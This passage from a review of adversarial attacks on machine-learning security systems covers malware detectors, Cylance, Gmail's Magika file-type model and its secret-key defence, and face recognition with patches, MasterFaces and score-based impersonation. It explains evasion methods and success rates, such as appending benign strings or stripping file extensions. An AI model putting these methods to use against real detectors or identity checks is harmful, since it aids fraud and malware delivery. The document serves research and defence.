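| Architecture, features and training period | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average of all combinations | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

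Differences in features between surrogate and target mattered more than differences in architecture, and a different training period made no difference on average. If both models use the same features, an edit changes the same feature values for each, and only their decision boundaries differ. If the target uses fewer features, some edits change nothing it uses. If it uses more, the policy has learned only edits that affect a small part of the target's features.

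The comparison allows one submission for a finished sample but up to 20 for the policy, which can adjust after each verdict. On average, the policy needed up to three queries to overtake the finished samples, so an attacker who can submit a file only once may do better with a finished sample.

Much of the success also comes from the edits and repeated attempts rather than from learning. When McFadden and colleagues chose the edits and the timing of submissions at random, the attack still evaded the target in 59.4% of cases, compared with 78.8% for the learned policy. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, adapted to the same rules, reached 65.2%.

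The hardest target was DRMD, a detector that was itself trained by reinforcement learning. When architecture, features and training period all differed, the policy evaded DRMD 41.1% of the time, while finished adversarial samples evaded it only 4.2% of the time.

McFadden and colleagues calculated these success rates rather than measuring them on finished apps. They recorded how each piece of code changes the features, then added up the effects. This let them run 379,680 evaluations in the whole study, but Pierazzi and colleagues warned that the same code can have different side effects in different programs. Building and running a random sample of the apps would show how much this matters. The rates also depend on which pieces of code were available, so an attacker with other edits might achieve higher ones.

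### Detectors that watch a program run

A behaviour-based detector records what a program does, such as which files it opens and which system functions it calls. The attack on DREBIN would not work against this kind of detector, because the code it adds never runs. The attacker has to change what the program does while still achieving the same result.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack of this kind by Rosenberg and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The networks classified Windows programs by their sequence of system calls. Without access to the networks' parameters, Rosenberg and colleagues added valid calls that had no practical effect, and used a monitoring tool to check that the original calls and their results stayed the same. The altered programs also evaded other types of classifier, including random forests.

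Pierazzi and colleagues see two weaknesses in this attack. A defender could recognize calls that do nothing, such as a request to read zero bytes, and remove them from the record before classification. The method of inserting the calls also resembles a known malware technique, which could itself trigger detection. Both objections are plausible, but Pierazzi and colleagues argue for them without testing such a defence.

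An attacker can also change the behaviour itself. Rullo gives the example of ransomware that stops encrypting files directly and makes another program do it. The harm is the same, but the recorded behaviour looks quite different. This takes more programming than adding unused content. Behaviour-based detection also takes defenders more time, because they have to run every file instead of just examining it.

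### Commercial products

The best-documented evasion of a commercial classifier is the 2019 bypass of Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product based on a neural network. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reported that Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney company Skylight Cyber analysed the product and found a strong bias towards a particular video game. SC Media traced this bias to Cylance's decision to whitelist some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Appending strings from the game to a malicious file was often enough to make the product classify it as harmless.

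Reported success rates differ. Skylight, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, said the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on almost 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, reports about 85% and notes that Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Cylance also disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". Even at 50%, an attacker with several malicious files would soon find one that passed, and CERT considered the effort low because the attacker did not have to rewrite the malware.

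Cylance released a fix on 21 July 2019, three days after Skylight published its findings. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT expected the fix to block attacks using the particular strings and make similar attacks harder, but doubted that it removed the underlying weakness, because attackers could probably still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. CERT also expected Skylight's method of finding such features to work on other products. It inferred this from attacks on image classifiers, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes them harder to manipulate.

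*EMBER2024* (2025) introduced a dataset of more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files in six formats, collected between September 2023 and December 2024. It includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that at first evaded every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many products at once. The tree model that detected 94.48% of ordinary malicious files did substantially worse on these.

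The challenge set shows that real malware sometimes gets past all of these scanners, but not how. Some malware writers may have altered their files until the scanners missed them, while others may have written something new. The set doesn't give an evasion rate either, because it leaves out any malicious file that nobody has identified yet. A VirusTotal scan also isn't a full test of an installed product, which may catch a program once it starts to run.

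### What malware authors do

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom compute gradients because easier methods work. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. They think the most practical attacks are simple changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. This argument concerns network traffic, where outsiders can rarely query the detector. Trial and error is easier for a malware author, who can install an antivirus product and test files on it in private.

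Many supposed real-world cases don't involve criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published examples, mostly from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, even when the target was a real product. Researchers also developed the Cylance bypass.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect, since none of the experiments above observed what malware authors do. Some of it supports Apruzzese and colleagues. The random version of REPLICANT used no gradients and learned nothing, yet it evaded most detectors in most cases. It did start from a collection of useful code, so its search was not completely uninformed.

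Malware authors may not need adversarial examples when detectors lose accuracy quickly. McFadden and colleagues report that their detectors misclassified 63.8% of malware from 2022 before any attack. The detectors' F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged 80.4 out of 100 in the first month after training but only 26.7 over three years. Nobody updated these research models, and a company that retrains its product regularly should do better.

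Other evidence suggests that simple evasion methods can make detection more likely. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that antivirus companies often treat a program as malicious just because its author has disguised or compressed the code. This gives malware authors a reason to prefer changes that look ordinary. Automation also makes sophisticated attacks easier, because one skilled person can build a tool that many others use. Nobody can easily tell from a finished file whether its author used a gradient or trial and error, so the lack of known gradient-based attacks is only weak evidence that there are none.

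A lack of gradients would not make a classifier safe. Nasr and colleagues, who used gradients to attack the file-type model in Gmail's malware scanning, argue that an attacker could use random search instead. Random search would probably need more attempts. Their own search gained little from trying more candidates beyond a certain point, because they had already used the gradient to find the bytes that mattered most.

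## A case in full: the file-type model in Gmail's malware scanning

In a study published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type, such as PDF or JavaScript. Gmail uses the result to choose a malware scanner for each attachment. Magika doesn't decide whether a file is malicious, but if it gets the type wrong, a malicious file may go to a scanner built for something else. The researchers examined this weakness in both the model and Gmail, then tested six defences, the last of which Google put into use.

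### What Magika does in Gmail

Gmail's malware scanner processes more than 300 billion attachments a week, according to Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020). The most thorough scanners are too slow and resource-intensive to run on all of them. Gmail therefore looks for signs of known malware first, then identifies the file's type and sends it to one or more scanners designed for that type.

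Older tools identify file types with handwritten rules, which work well for formats with a fixed header but poorly for program code and other text. For example, one widely used tool recognizes a line of JavaScript only if there are no spaces around the equals sign (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, *Magika*, 2024). The Magika model instead learned from 24 million files. It takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and computes a probability for each of 113 types. If no type reaches its confidence threshold, it outputs a generic "text" or "unknown".

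Magika's average F1 score was 99%, compared with 88% for the best older tool on the file types that tool supported. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sent several million files a day to Office document scanners that would otherwise have missed them. Google's *Magika* (2024) reported that the company's specialized document scanners could examine 11% more files as a result.

The 99% figure is weak evidence of how well Magika handles malware, because Fratantonio and colleagues left out every VirusTotal file that any antivirus product flagged as malicious. They did so because such files are more likely to be disguised as another type. They also warned that attackers could use the public model to find small changes that make it misidentify a file, and that making it resistant would take significant work. Gmail adopted Magika anyway for its accuracy, and came to depend on it for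 the types that other tools identified less well.

### The white-box attack

Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail was using the same ones. Nasr and colleagues confirmed this by sending several files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with that of the public version. Anyone who downloaded Magika could therefore have computed a white-box attack on part of Gmail's malware scanning.

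The test set contained 1,130 files, ten of each type. Nasr and colleagues chose the changes with their greedy coordinate search and at first ignored whether the altered files still worked. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files, and more than half needed fewer than three.

They then attacked files that had to stay valid, in seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. The search could change only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. With up to 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, and with no limit it always succeeded. Office files needed the most changes. Magika examines only a small part of a file of several megabytes, so 13 bytes are 0.85% of its input.

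These success rates measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often malware was missed. The 1,130 files came from Magika's own test data, which excluded known malware from VirusTotal. A misidentified file may also still reach the right scanner. For example, a Word document that Magika mistakes for a spreadsheet would presumably still go to a scanner for Office files. Nasr and colleagues checked that the files in their Gmail demonstration kept their malicious behaviour, but they didn't do this for all seven formats.

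### The test through Gmail

With the Gmail team's permission, Nasr and colleagues tried the attack on the real service. They altered a malicious PDF so that Magika no longer recognized its type, then sent it to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

This took more than making Magika misclassify the file, because Gmail also applied rules based on file extensions. It blocked files ending in ".exe" immediately and appeared to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika's output was. Nasr and colleagues therefore used a test file with no extension, which they also had to get past older file-type tools. A file without an extension is less useful to an attacker because the recipient's computer may not open it with the right program. This one opened normally on a version of Ubuntu Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to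 restore the extension.

Nasr and colleagues also chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so that the check for known malware would not stop it. This makes the result harder to interpret, because Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed the file too. The best control would be the same PDF with its extension removed but its bytes unchanged. If Gmail blocked that file and delivered the altered one, the difference would be due to the attack. Nasr and colleagues report no result for this control.

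The test shows that the attack can work from end to end, but one delivered file isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The 90% figure is for fooling Magika, and the rate for getting malware past Gmail as a whole is unknown. It is probably much lower for ordinary malicious attachments that keep their extensions.

### Keeping the production model private

The simplest defence was for Google to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the new parameters private, which would leave the attacker with only a transfer attack. Nasr and colleagues assumed that this attacker knew the public design and training code and could collect similar files. They gathered 20 million files to train the surrogate models.

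With one surrogate and ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% for the white-box attack. Adding more surrogates brought the success rate close to the white-box level. Training a surrogate takes fairly little compute in this case, since Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original Magika in just under a week on a single consumer graphics card.

A private model with a different architecture was harder to fool when the attacker used only one surrogate. The attacker could again improve transfer by training surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers. Nasr and colleagues conclude that even this doesn't guarantee evasion if the defender has substantial computing resources.

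They next hid which parts of the file the model used. The private model still took in 1,536 bytes, but the starting positions and lengths of its three segments were secret. Attacks developed on a single surrogate then often failed, probably in part because they changed bytes that the private model didn't use or received in a different place. When the attacker trained more surrogates with randomly chosen positions, up to 4,096 surrogates, success eventually rose above 90%. The attacker could also send test files and observe the results to narrow down the likely positions, and then needed fewer surrogates.

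### Separating the gradients

A transfer attack depends on the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. "Similarity unpairing", a method by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, tries to reduce that cosine directly. The defender keeps the original model private and trains the version for publication a little further with the loss

L = cross-entropy + λ · C

where C is the cosine similarity between the two models' input gradients and λ is its weight. The first term keeps the public model accurate, while the second penalizes it for responding to changes in the same way as the private one. If the cosine were 0.05 instead of 0.3, a small perturbation computed on the public model would raise the private model's loss by only a sixth as much.

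Unpairing had little effect on the public model's accuracy and made a single public model less useful as a surrogate. But the attacker could apply the same procedure to the public model to create more versions and attack them all together, which greatly reduced the number of bytes needed for a 90% success rate. Unpairing also leaves the private model unchanged, so an attacker could ignore the published parameters and train surrogates from scratch, as in the attack on the retrained copy.

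### Adversarial training

Nasr and colleagues also trained a private model on a mixture of ordinary files and adversarial examples. They computed the examples on the public model, whereas adversarial training normally computes them on the model being trained. The private model became more robust to small changes, but almost every attack succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for.

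| Bytes changed in training examples | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 15 | below 90% |

A loss of two percentage points is serious at Gmail's scale. If the test accuracy carried over to 300 billion attachments a week, Gmail would misidentify six billion more files a week. The real number could be quite different because the test set contained equal numbers of each file type, which ordinary mail does not. Nasr and colleagues also expected that an attacker could train surrogates in the same way, and they did not pursue this defence further.

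### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Google deployed transforms Magika's 1,536 bytes before they reach the network, using part of a common encryption method called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks by repeating a round of steps that replaces bytes with other values, moves them, mixes them together and combines them with a secret key. The defence divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks and applies one round to each.

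Full AES uses at least ten rounds, after which changing one bit of a block changes about half of the bits in the result. This helps keep the data secret, but it makes classification much harder because two nearly identical headers would no longer have anything recognizable in common. After one standard round, a change to one byte affects only four of the 16 bytes, so the network can still learn useful patterns. Accuracy fell significantly when Nasr and colleagues added rounds, and it also fell when they used a mode of AES that makes each block depend on the previous one. In the mode they chose, the same 16 bytes always produce the same result.

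Ignoring the mixing step, suppose that changing a byte from 37 to 112 fools a surrogate because its key turns 112 into a value that its network associates with another file type. The private model's key turns 112 into a different value, so the same change has an unrelated effect. Guessing the key is also much harder than guessing hidden positions, because an AES key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, while shifting three segments by a few hundred bytes allows a limited number of arrangements, many of them similar. A single round would be weak as encryption, but an attacker who sees only how Gmail handles a file never sees the scrambled bytes.

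Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only about 20% of the time. Training 512 surrogates at a week each would take almost ten years on one graphics card. An attacker could probably do it in much less time, because Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

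The comparison with the other defences isn't entirely fair, because the attack on hidden positions used up to eight times as many surrogates. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors caused by changing so many bytes, rather than transfer.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) had already applied secret scrambling to images and tested it against attackers who guessed keys, including one who computed perturbations using 30 keys. Nasr and colleagues think scrambling works for file types because the types differ so clearly that their patterns survive it. They doubt it would suit tasks with subtler patterns.

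### What the deployed defence leaves open

The scrambling protects against attacks built on surrogates, and only while the key stays secret. An attacker who obtained the key and parameters could compute a white-box attack as before. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also search for changes by querying the private model directly, and would succeed more often than with transfer. Anyone can get some feedback by sending files to their own Gmail account, as the researchers did, although Google can limit or investigate repeated attempts.

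Nasr and colleagues also found that the defended model could fail when they changed a large number of bytes, even at random. Many common formats leave room for more than 1,000 harmless byte changes near the start of a file, so a real attacker has little reason to stop at 50. The 20% figure is useful for comparing defences, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed by changing as many bytes as the format allows.

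The public model, Magika, can also be fooled without gradients because it ignores most of a long file. Lagadec (2025) exploited this in *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*. He made a simple change to more than 1,000 malicious scripts, and the model identified every one as plain text. He did not test Gmail, whose other rules might have caught them. Scrambling alone would not fix this, because it affects only the bytes the model examines.

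Nasr and colleagues say that none of the attacks in their paper still work against Gmail, though elsewhere in the paper they say only that the attacks are "unlikely to remain effective". Seven of the ten authors also co-wrote the original Magika paper. Their access made the Gmail test and the deployment possible, but outsiders cannot check the private model, and no independent test of it has appeared.

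### A file-type model as a security component

Magika's developers had not designed it to resist attack, but Gmail's use of it gave attackers a reason to target it. An attacker could try to make Magika misidentify a file so that it never reached the specialized scanner, which is easier than fooling the scanner if Magika is the less robust of the two. Even a thorough test of the PDF scanner on PDFs would not reveal this problem.

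Other checks can limit the damage. In 2020, Google described Gmail as running several scanners in parallel and combining their results into one decision, so sending a file to the wrong specialist does not necessarily remove all protection. In the Gmail test, the extension rules forced the attacker to send a less convenient file. Lagadec argues that judging a file only by its contents is the basic mistake, because operating systems usually choose a program by the extension. He proposes checking whether the contents match the extension and relying on contents alone only when there is no usable extension. The PDF in the Gmail test would have been judged by its contents alone under this rule. A mail service could treat files without a usable extension as uncertain and run more scanners on them, which would take far less computation than running every scanner on every file.

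Removing Magika would not necessarily make Gmail safer, since the older tools misidentified more files and are also easy to fool. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to make the model hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. By that standard, a defence can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can still evade it.

Keeping the public and private models separate also lets Google continue to publish Magika. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), released a few weeks after the study, introduced a public version that recognizes more than 200 file types. According to Lagadec, the current model examines the first and last 1,024 bytes of a file and no longer uses the middle, so the 5-byte and 13-byte results may not apply to it. The announcement doesn't discuss resistance to attack, and other companies that use the public version to route files don't have the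 protection of Gmail's secret key.

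## Face recognition: avoiding a match and forcing one

An attacker usually wants a face recognition system either to miss a match with their own stored photograph (avoidance, often called dodging) or to match them to a particular other person (impersonation). Avoidance is usually easier because almost any large change to the embedding prevents the match.

### The similarity threshold

Most current systems compare two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

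cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two face embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold τ. Photographs of unrelated people usually score close to 0.

Suppose τ is 0.4. A new photograph of a woman has a similarity of 0.7 with her stored photograph and 0 with the stored photograph of a certain man. An attack turns the new embedding e by 60 degrees towards some direction u at right angles to it:

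e' = cos 60° · e + sin 60° · u ≈ 0.5e + 0.87u

If u is random, it is nearly at right angles to both stored embeddings, as random directions in 512 dimensions are. The similarity to her own photograph falls to about 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the system misses the match, while the similarity to the man's photograph stays near 0. For the system to match her to him, u needs a cosine of at least 0.46 with his embedding to reach the threshold of 0.4 (0.87 × 0.46 = 0.4). An attack computed on a surrogate might reach a cosine of only 0.3, which gives a similarity of 0.26. That is too low for impersonation, but the attack would still prevent a match with her own photograph.

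The threshold affects the two aims in opposite ways:

| Threshold | The woman's own match (similarity 0.35) | Cosine that u needs for impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Still found | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | Missed | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | Missed | 0.58 |

Even without an attacker, a higher threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, but makes the system miss more genuine matches. A search through a million faces produces about 100 false matches at a rate of one in 10,000, and about one at a rate of one in a million. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking High Confidence* that NIST's benchmark for one-to-one comparison uses a rate of one in a million. Amazon advises police users of its Rekognition service to require a confidence score of at least 99 out of 100. Many attack papers use a false match rate of 1% or 0.1%, and an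 impersonation that succeeds at those rates may fail at a stricter setting.

### Printed glasses and a forehead patch

The best-known early physical attack, described in *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), used printed eyeglass frames. The researchers computed coloured patterns for the frames with full access to the target networks. They optimized each pattern over several photographs of the wearer and favoured smooth colours that a printer could reproduce. Three people then wore the frames in front of a camera indoors. Avoidance worked in at least 80% of the video frames in every test, while impersonation worked in 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the person they were imitating. The networks matched each face to a fixed list of at most 143 people, so the tests did not involve the kind of similarity threshold that most systems now use.

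In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey rectangular patch for the forehead without using gradients. The patch was meant only to avoid a match, and the same one had to work for everybody. Their search started from a blank patch. In each round, it tried 32 random blurred spots and kept the one that most reduced the similarity between photographs of the same person, as measured by the ArcFace network. The abstract gives a total of about 10,000 queries, but the description of the method gives about 20,000.

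They first added the patch digitally to photographs from a standard collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and tested it on two further networks that the search had not used. The table gives the share of matches that each network missed.

| What covered the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Piece of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
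| Computed patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The patch clearly works on ArcFace, where neither of the simple coverings had much effect. The 86.4% failure rate on FaceNet is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because a piece of someone else's forehead alone caused 68.2% of matches to fail. Computing the patch on ArcFace added only about 18 percentage points on FaceNet, compared with about 41 on SphereFace.

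Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera for a minute, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Kaznacheev and colleagues report no figures for the same people wearing a plain patch or no patch, so some of these errors may come from movement, lighting or the covered forehead. Even a high error rate per frame may not be enough to avoid a match, because ArcFace still recognized the wearers in about a third of the frames and a surveillance system can identify someone from a few good frames.

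### How the system crops and aligns the face

The attacker controls the photograph, but the network receives a crop that other software makes from it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much this step affects attacks by running three avoidance attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities. The attacks had full access to ArcFace, the recognition system's network, but didn't always use the same face detector as the system.

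The attack's success depended heavily on which face detector the system used. One attack worked on every photograph when the system used Centerface, the detector the attack was computed with, but on only 22% when the system used a detector from the OpenCV software library. The two detectors draw the box around a face differently, so the perturbation reached the network at a different position and scale. Switching to a detector that draws similar boxes reduced the success rate much less, sometimes by only 1%.

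The method of resizing the crop hardly mattered, with one clear exception among the attacks on systems with different resizing methods. Croft and colleagues computed a momentum attack with nearest-neighbour resizing, the crudest method, and it barely changed the embeddings whatever method the system used. They don't explain why. Computing an attack over a random mix of detectors and resizing methods made it more reliable. For one attack, this raised the success rate against the OpenCV detector from 66% to 90%.

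Croft and colleagues left out alignment, the step that rotates and scales a face so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in standard positions. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) reports that alignment removes most of the differences between detectors, so the drop from 100% to 22% would probably be smaller in a complete system.

Alignment can still weaken an attack designed without it in mind. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared two ways of preparing 1,000 altered photographs for the network. A standard momentum attack avoided a match 54.8% of the time when they resized the whole image, as many researchers do, but only 24.3% of the time when they detected, aligned and cropped the face in the same files. The success rate of their own, stronger attack fell from 92.9% to 86.0%.

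The aligned crop caused this loss by resampling the face, not by cutting off part of the perturbation. It uses a finer grid than the resized image, which blurs a pattern the attacker tuned to the coarser grid. Shifting the grid by half a pixel, with the same scale and crop, lowered the momentum attack's success by up to 55.5 percentage points. The stronger attack lost at most 3.5 points because it relies on broader patterns.

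### Results on commercial services

In *SAP-DIFF*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patches for impersonation. On three research networks, the patches succeeded on 93% to 98% of LFW image pairs after an average of about 33 queries. This attack only works if the system returns its embeddings, which commercial services generally don't do, so for three Chinese services the researchers computed the patches on research networks and relied on transfer.

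| Service | Patches from one surrogate | Patches from three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Aliyun | 0% | 5.5% |
| iFLYTEK | 6% | 19.5% |

Attacks built on an ensemble of surrogates usually transfer better because the surrogates' quirks partly cancel, but here the gain varied enormously. Wang and colleagues suggest that Face++ may use a network similar to their surrogates, which is plausible, but they couldn't check. They also added the patches digitally, so the results don't show how often a printed patch would work through a camera.

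Other recent papers report results on commercial systems in a form that is harder to interpret. In *ADV-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) generated altered faces that research networks matched to the chosen person 85.9% of the time, at a nominal false match rate of 1%. For Face++, they plotted the confidence scores for 100 pairs of faces from each of two datasets but gave no success rate. An average score can't replace a success rate. With a threshold of 80, for example, scores of 95 and 45 would include one success and two scores of 70 would include none, though both pairs average 70.

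The highest success rate against a commercial system comes from a different kind of attack, which Kim and colleagues used to impersonate people on Amazon Rekognition 92.8% of the time at the threshold of 99 recommended for police use. They used LFW photographs and 100 queries per person. An earlier version of the approach succeeded only 13.9% of the time at a threshold of 90.

The attack uses similarity scores to estimate the victim's embedding. Suppose embeddings have only three dimensions and a length of 1, and the victim's is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). A trial face with the embedding (1, 0, 0) would get a score of 0.6, and one with (0, 1, 0) would get 0.64. The attacker can use these two scores to estimate the victim's embedding as (0.6, 0.64, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the real one. A second network then turns the estimate into a picture of a face.

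Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so 100 scores leave most of them unmeasured. But faces vary much more in some directions than in others, and Kim and colleagues chose trial faces that cover the directions with the most variation. They also corrected for differences between their own network's embeddings and the service's. On open-source networks, with a false match rate of one in a million, the attack succeeded 33% to 89% of the time.

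The attack builds a new face instead of slightly altering an existing one, so the resulting picture isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. It also needs a numerical score for each comparison with the victim's stored face. An outsider would have trouble getting those scores from a login screen, which normally shows only whether the attempt succeeded. The result is more worrying for services that expose scores to their users, and it shows that a strict threshold alone can't protect them.

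### MasterFaces and the false match rate

An attacker who sees only acceptances and rejections can still try several faces and hope for a false match. With a false match rate of one in 100,000, trying 30 ordinary faces has about a 0.03% chance of success. A MasterFace is a generated face designed to match as many people as possible. It works because embeddings aren't spread evenly, so a face in a crowded region is close to more people's faces than an average face is.

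MasterFaces from a few years ago did no better than ordinary faces in later tests on modern systems. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain that these earlier faces were tied to the network used to make them. But many companies build their face checks on a commercial service, and often disclose which one. Anyone can buy access to the same service, measure the similarities between faces of their own choosing, and work out which regions are crowded with similar faces, as Paik and colleagues did for at most $100.

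In tests on open-source systems and systems based on Amazon Rekognition, faces made to force a match succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as ordinary faces, with 5 to 30 attempts and a false match rate of one in 100,000. Even if the highest ratio applied to all 30 attempts, the chance of getting into one particular account would be only about 0.3%. Across 10,000 accounts, that would mean about 28 successes, compared with three for ordinary faces.

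This attack exploits the statistics of matching without altering anyone's photograph. It also shows that a low false match rate in a benchmark doesn't measure resistance to an attacker, because the rate describes what Paik and colleagues call a zero-effort impostor, someone who makes no deliberate attempt to resemble anyone. Limiting the number of attempts helps against both.

### Privacy cloaks and the problem of later models

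To avoid recognition and protect their privacy, some people add a perturbation called a cloak to their own photographs before posting them online. Suppose a company collects the cloaked photographs and later searches them for a face from a street camera. If the cloak has moved the stored embeddings far enough, the search won't find the person. Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) were two early cloaking tools.

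This setting suits digital perturbations because the user controls the pixels directly, no camera distorts the pattern, and nobody checks whether the photograph shows a live person. But the user can't revise the perturbation in copies that other people have already made.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) object in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that a cloaked photograph has to fool every model anyone later runs on it. A company can keep the photographs and wait for a better model. It can also download the cloaking tool, cloak a large set of faces and train a model to recognize them. The researchers tried both approaches against Fawkes and LowKey and found that each could undo the protection. A better cloak would help only with new photographs. A cloak may still work against a company that never updates its model, but the user can't know which companies those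 are.

Researchers report high success rates for newer cloaks but often test them under conditions that are too easy. Parlayıcı and colleagues reviewed 13 methods published from 2021 to 2026 and found only one, from 2021, whose evaluation included face detection and alignment. Ten used the same four thresholds, which are supposed to give a false match rate of 1%. On whole images, these thresholds accepted 2.3% to 5.4% of comparisons between different people. A threshold that is too low makes avoidance look harder than it is and impersonation look easier.

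Many cloaks are designed to make a photograph match another person and are considered successful if it does. This doesn't necessarily stop the photograph from matching its owner. If the match threshold is 0.4, a photograph with a similarity of 0.5 to its owner and 0.45 to the other person matches both.

*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloak built into a face-editing tool. It reports an average impersonation rate of 86.5% on four research networks, each tested with a cloak optimized without it. But the networks also matched 10.4% of the unaltered photographs to the target, the person being impersonated, at thresholds meant to accept 1%. Part of this gap may come from using only four targets, some of whom may resemble many other people. In a harder test, the network searched a database that also contained another photograph of the person photographed, and the target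 came first in 58.5% of searches. This is better evidence of privacy, because the person photographed can't also have come first in those searches.

These results don't resolve the objection about later models. Flux-Guard's four research networks include FaceNet, which dates from 2015, and the paper gives only average confidence scores for its tests on the commercial systems Face++ and Aliyun.

Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the closest test of newer models, using three modern networks that were not used to compute the perturbations. Switching from whole images to aligned faces removed 90% to 98% of the momentum attack's protection on these networks and 20% to 69% of the stronger attack's. Including alignment in the optimization then raised protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on the modern networks and a commercial system. LowKey had already included alignment in 2021, but most later methods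 left it out.

Much of the apparent failure on newer models therefore came from preparing the cloak for the wrong crop, a problem the cloak's designers can fix. But the three networks already existed when Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the test, and their developers had not trained them to resist these cloaks. Answering Radiya-Dixit and colleagues would require storing cloaked photographs and testing them on models released later, including models trained on the cloaking tool's output.

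### Liveness checks, human review and documented fraud

A matcher only compares two faces for similarity. A banking app or an automated gate must also check that the image shows a live person in front of the camera. Liveness software looks for signs of a fake, such as unnatural texture, missing depth or the edge of a screen, and some systems prompt the user to turn their head. These checks are meant to stop presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a photograph, a video or a mask. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds prepared video into the software. Stopping that also requires checks on the device and the video stream.

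These checks affect adversarial attacks in different ways. The pictures that Kim and colleagues reconstructed exist only as files, so an attacker would have to display them on something or inject them. A person wearing a printed patch is physically present and may pass a liveness check. However, a gate can require an uncovered face, and a guard would probably notice a patterned rectangle on someone's forehead. An attacker can also include the liveness software in the optimization. In the Flux-Guard paper, Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method meant to fool the matcher and the liveness check together.

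Human review helps more against impersonation than against avoidance. An officer who compares two matched photographs may see that they show different people, but if the system misses a match, the officer may have nothing to review.

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023), NIST tested 82 liveness detection algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of presentation attack. Some algorithms detected two or three types well, but none detected all of them. The test covered only software that analyses ordinary images, so a phone that also measures depth with infrared light may do better.

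Documented fraud against face checks mostly involves fake or stolen faces. In 2021, Chinese media reported that prosecutors in Shanghai had charged two people with issuing false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan. The pair had bought photographs and personal data, animated the photographs and used a modified phone to feed the video into a government identity check. In 2023, Hong Kong police said that a gang with stolen identity cards had used deepfakes at least 20 times to pass face checks for loans and bank accounts.

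Neither case, as reported, involved an adversarial pattern. The matcher received an image that really looked like the victim, so making the matcher more robust to small perturbations would not have stopped the fraud. These cases are evidence only about impersonation. A bank may discover a false account when the money disappears, but a person who avoids recognition in a crowd usually leaves no record of it.

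## Vehicle perception: from a fooled detector to a wrong driving decision

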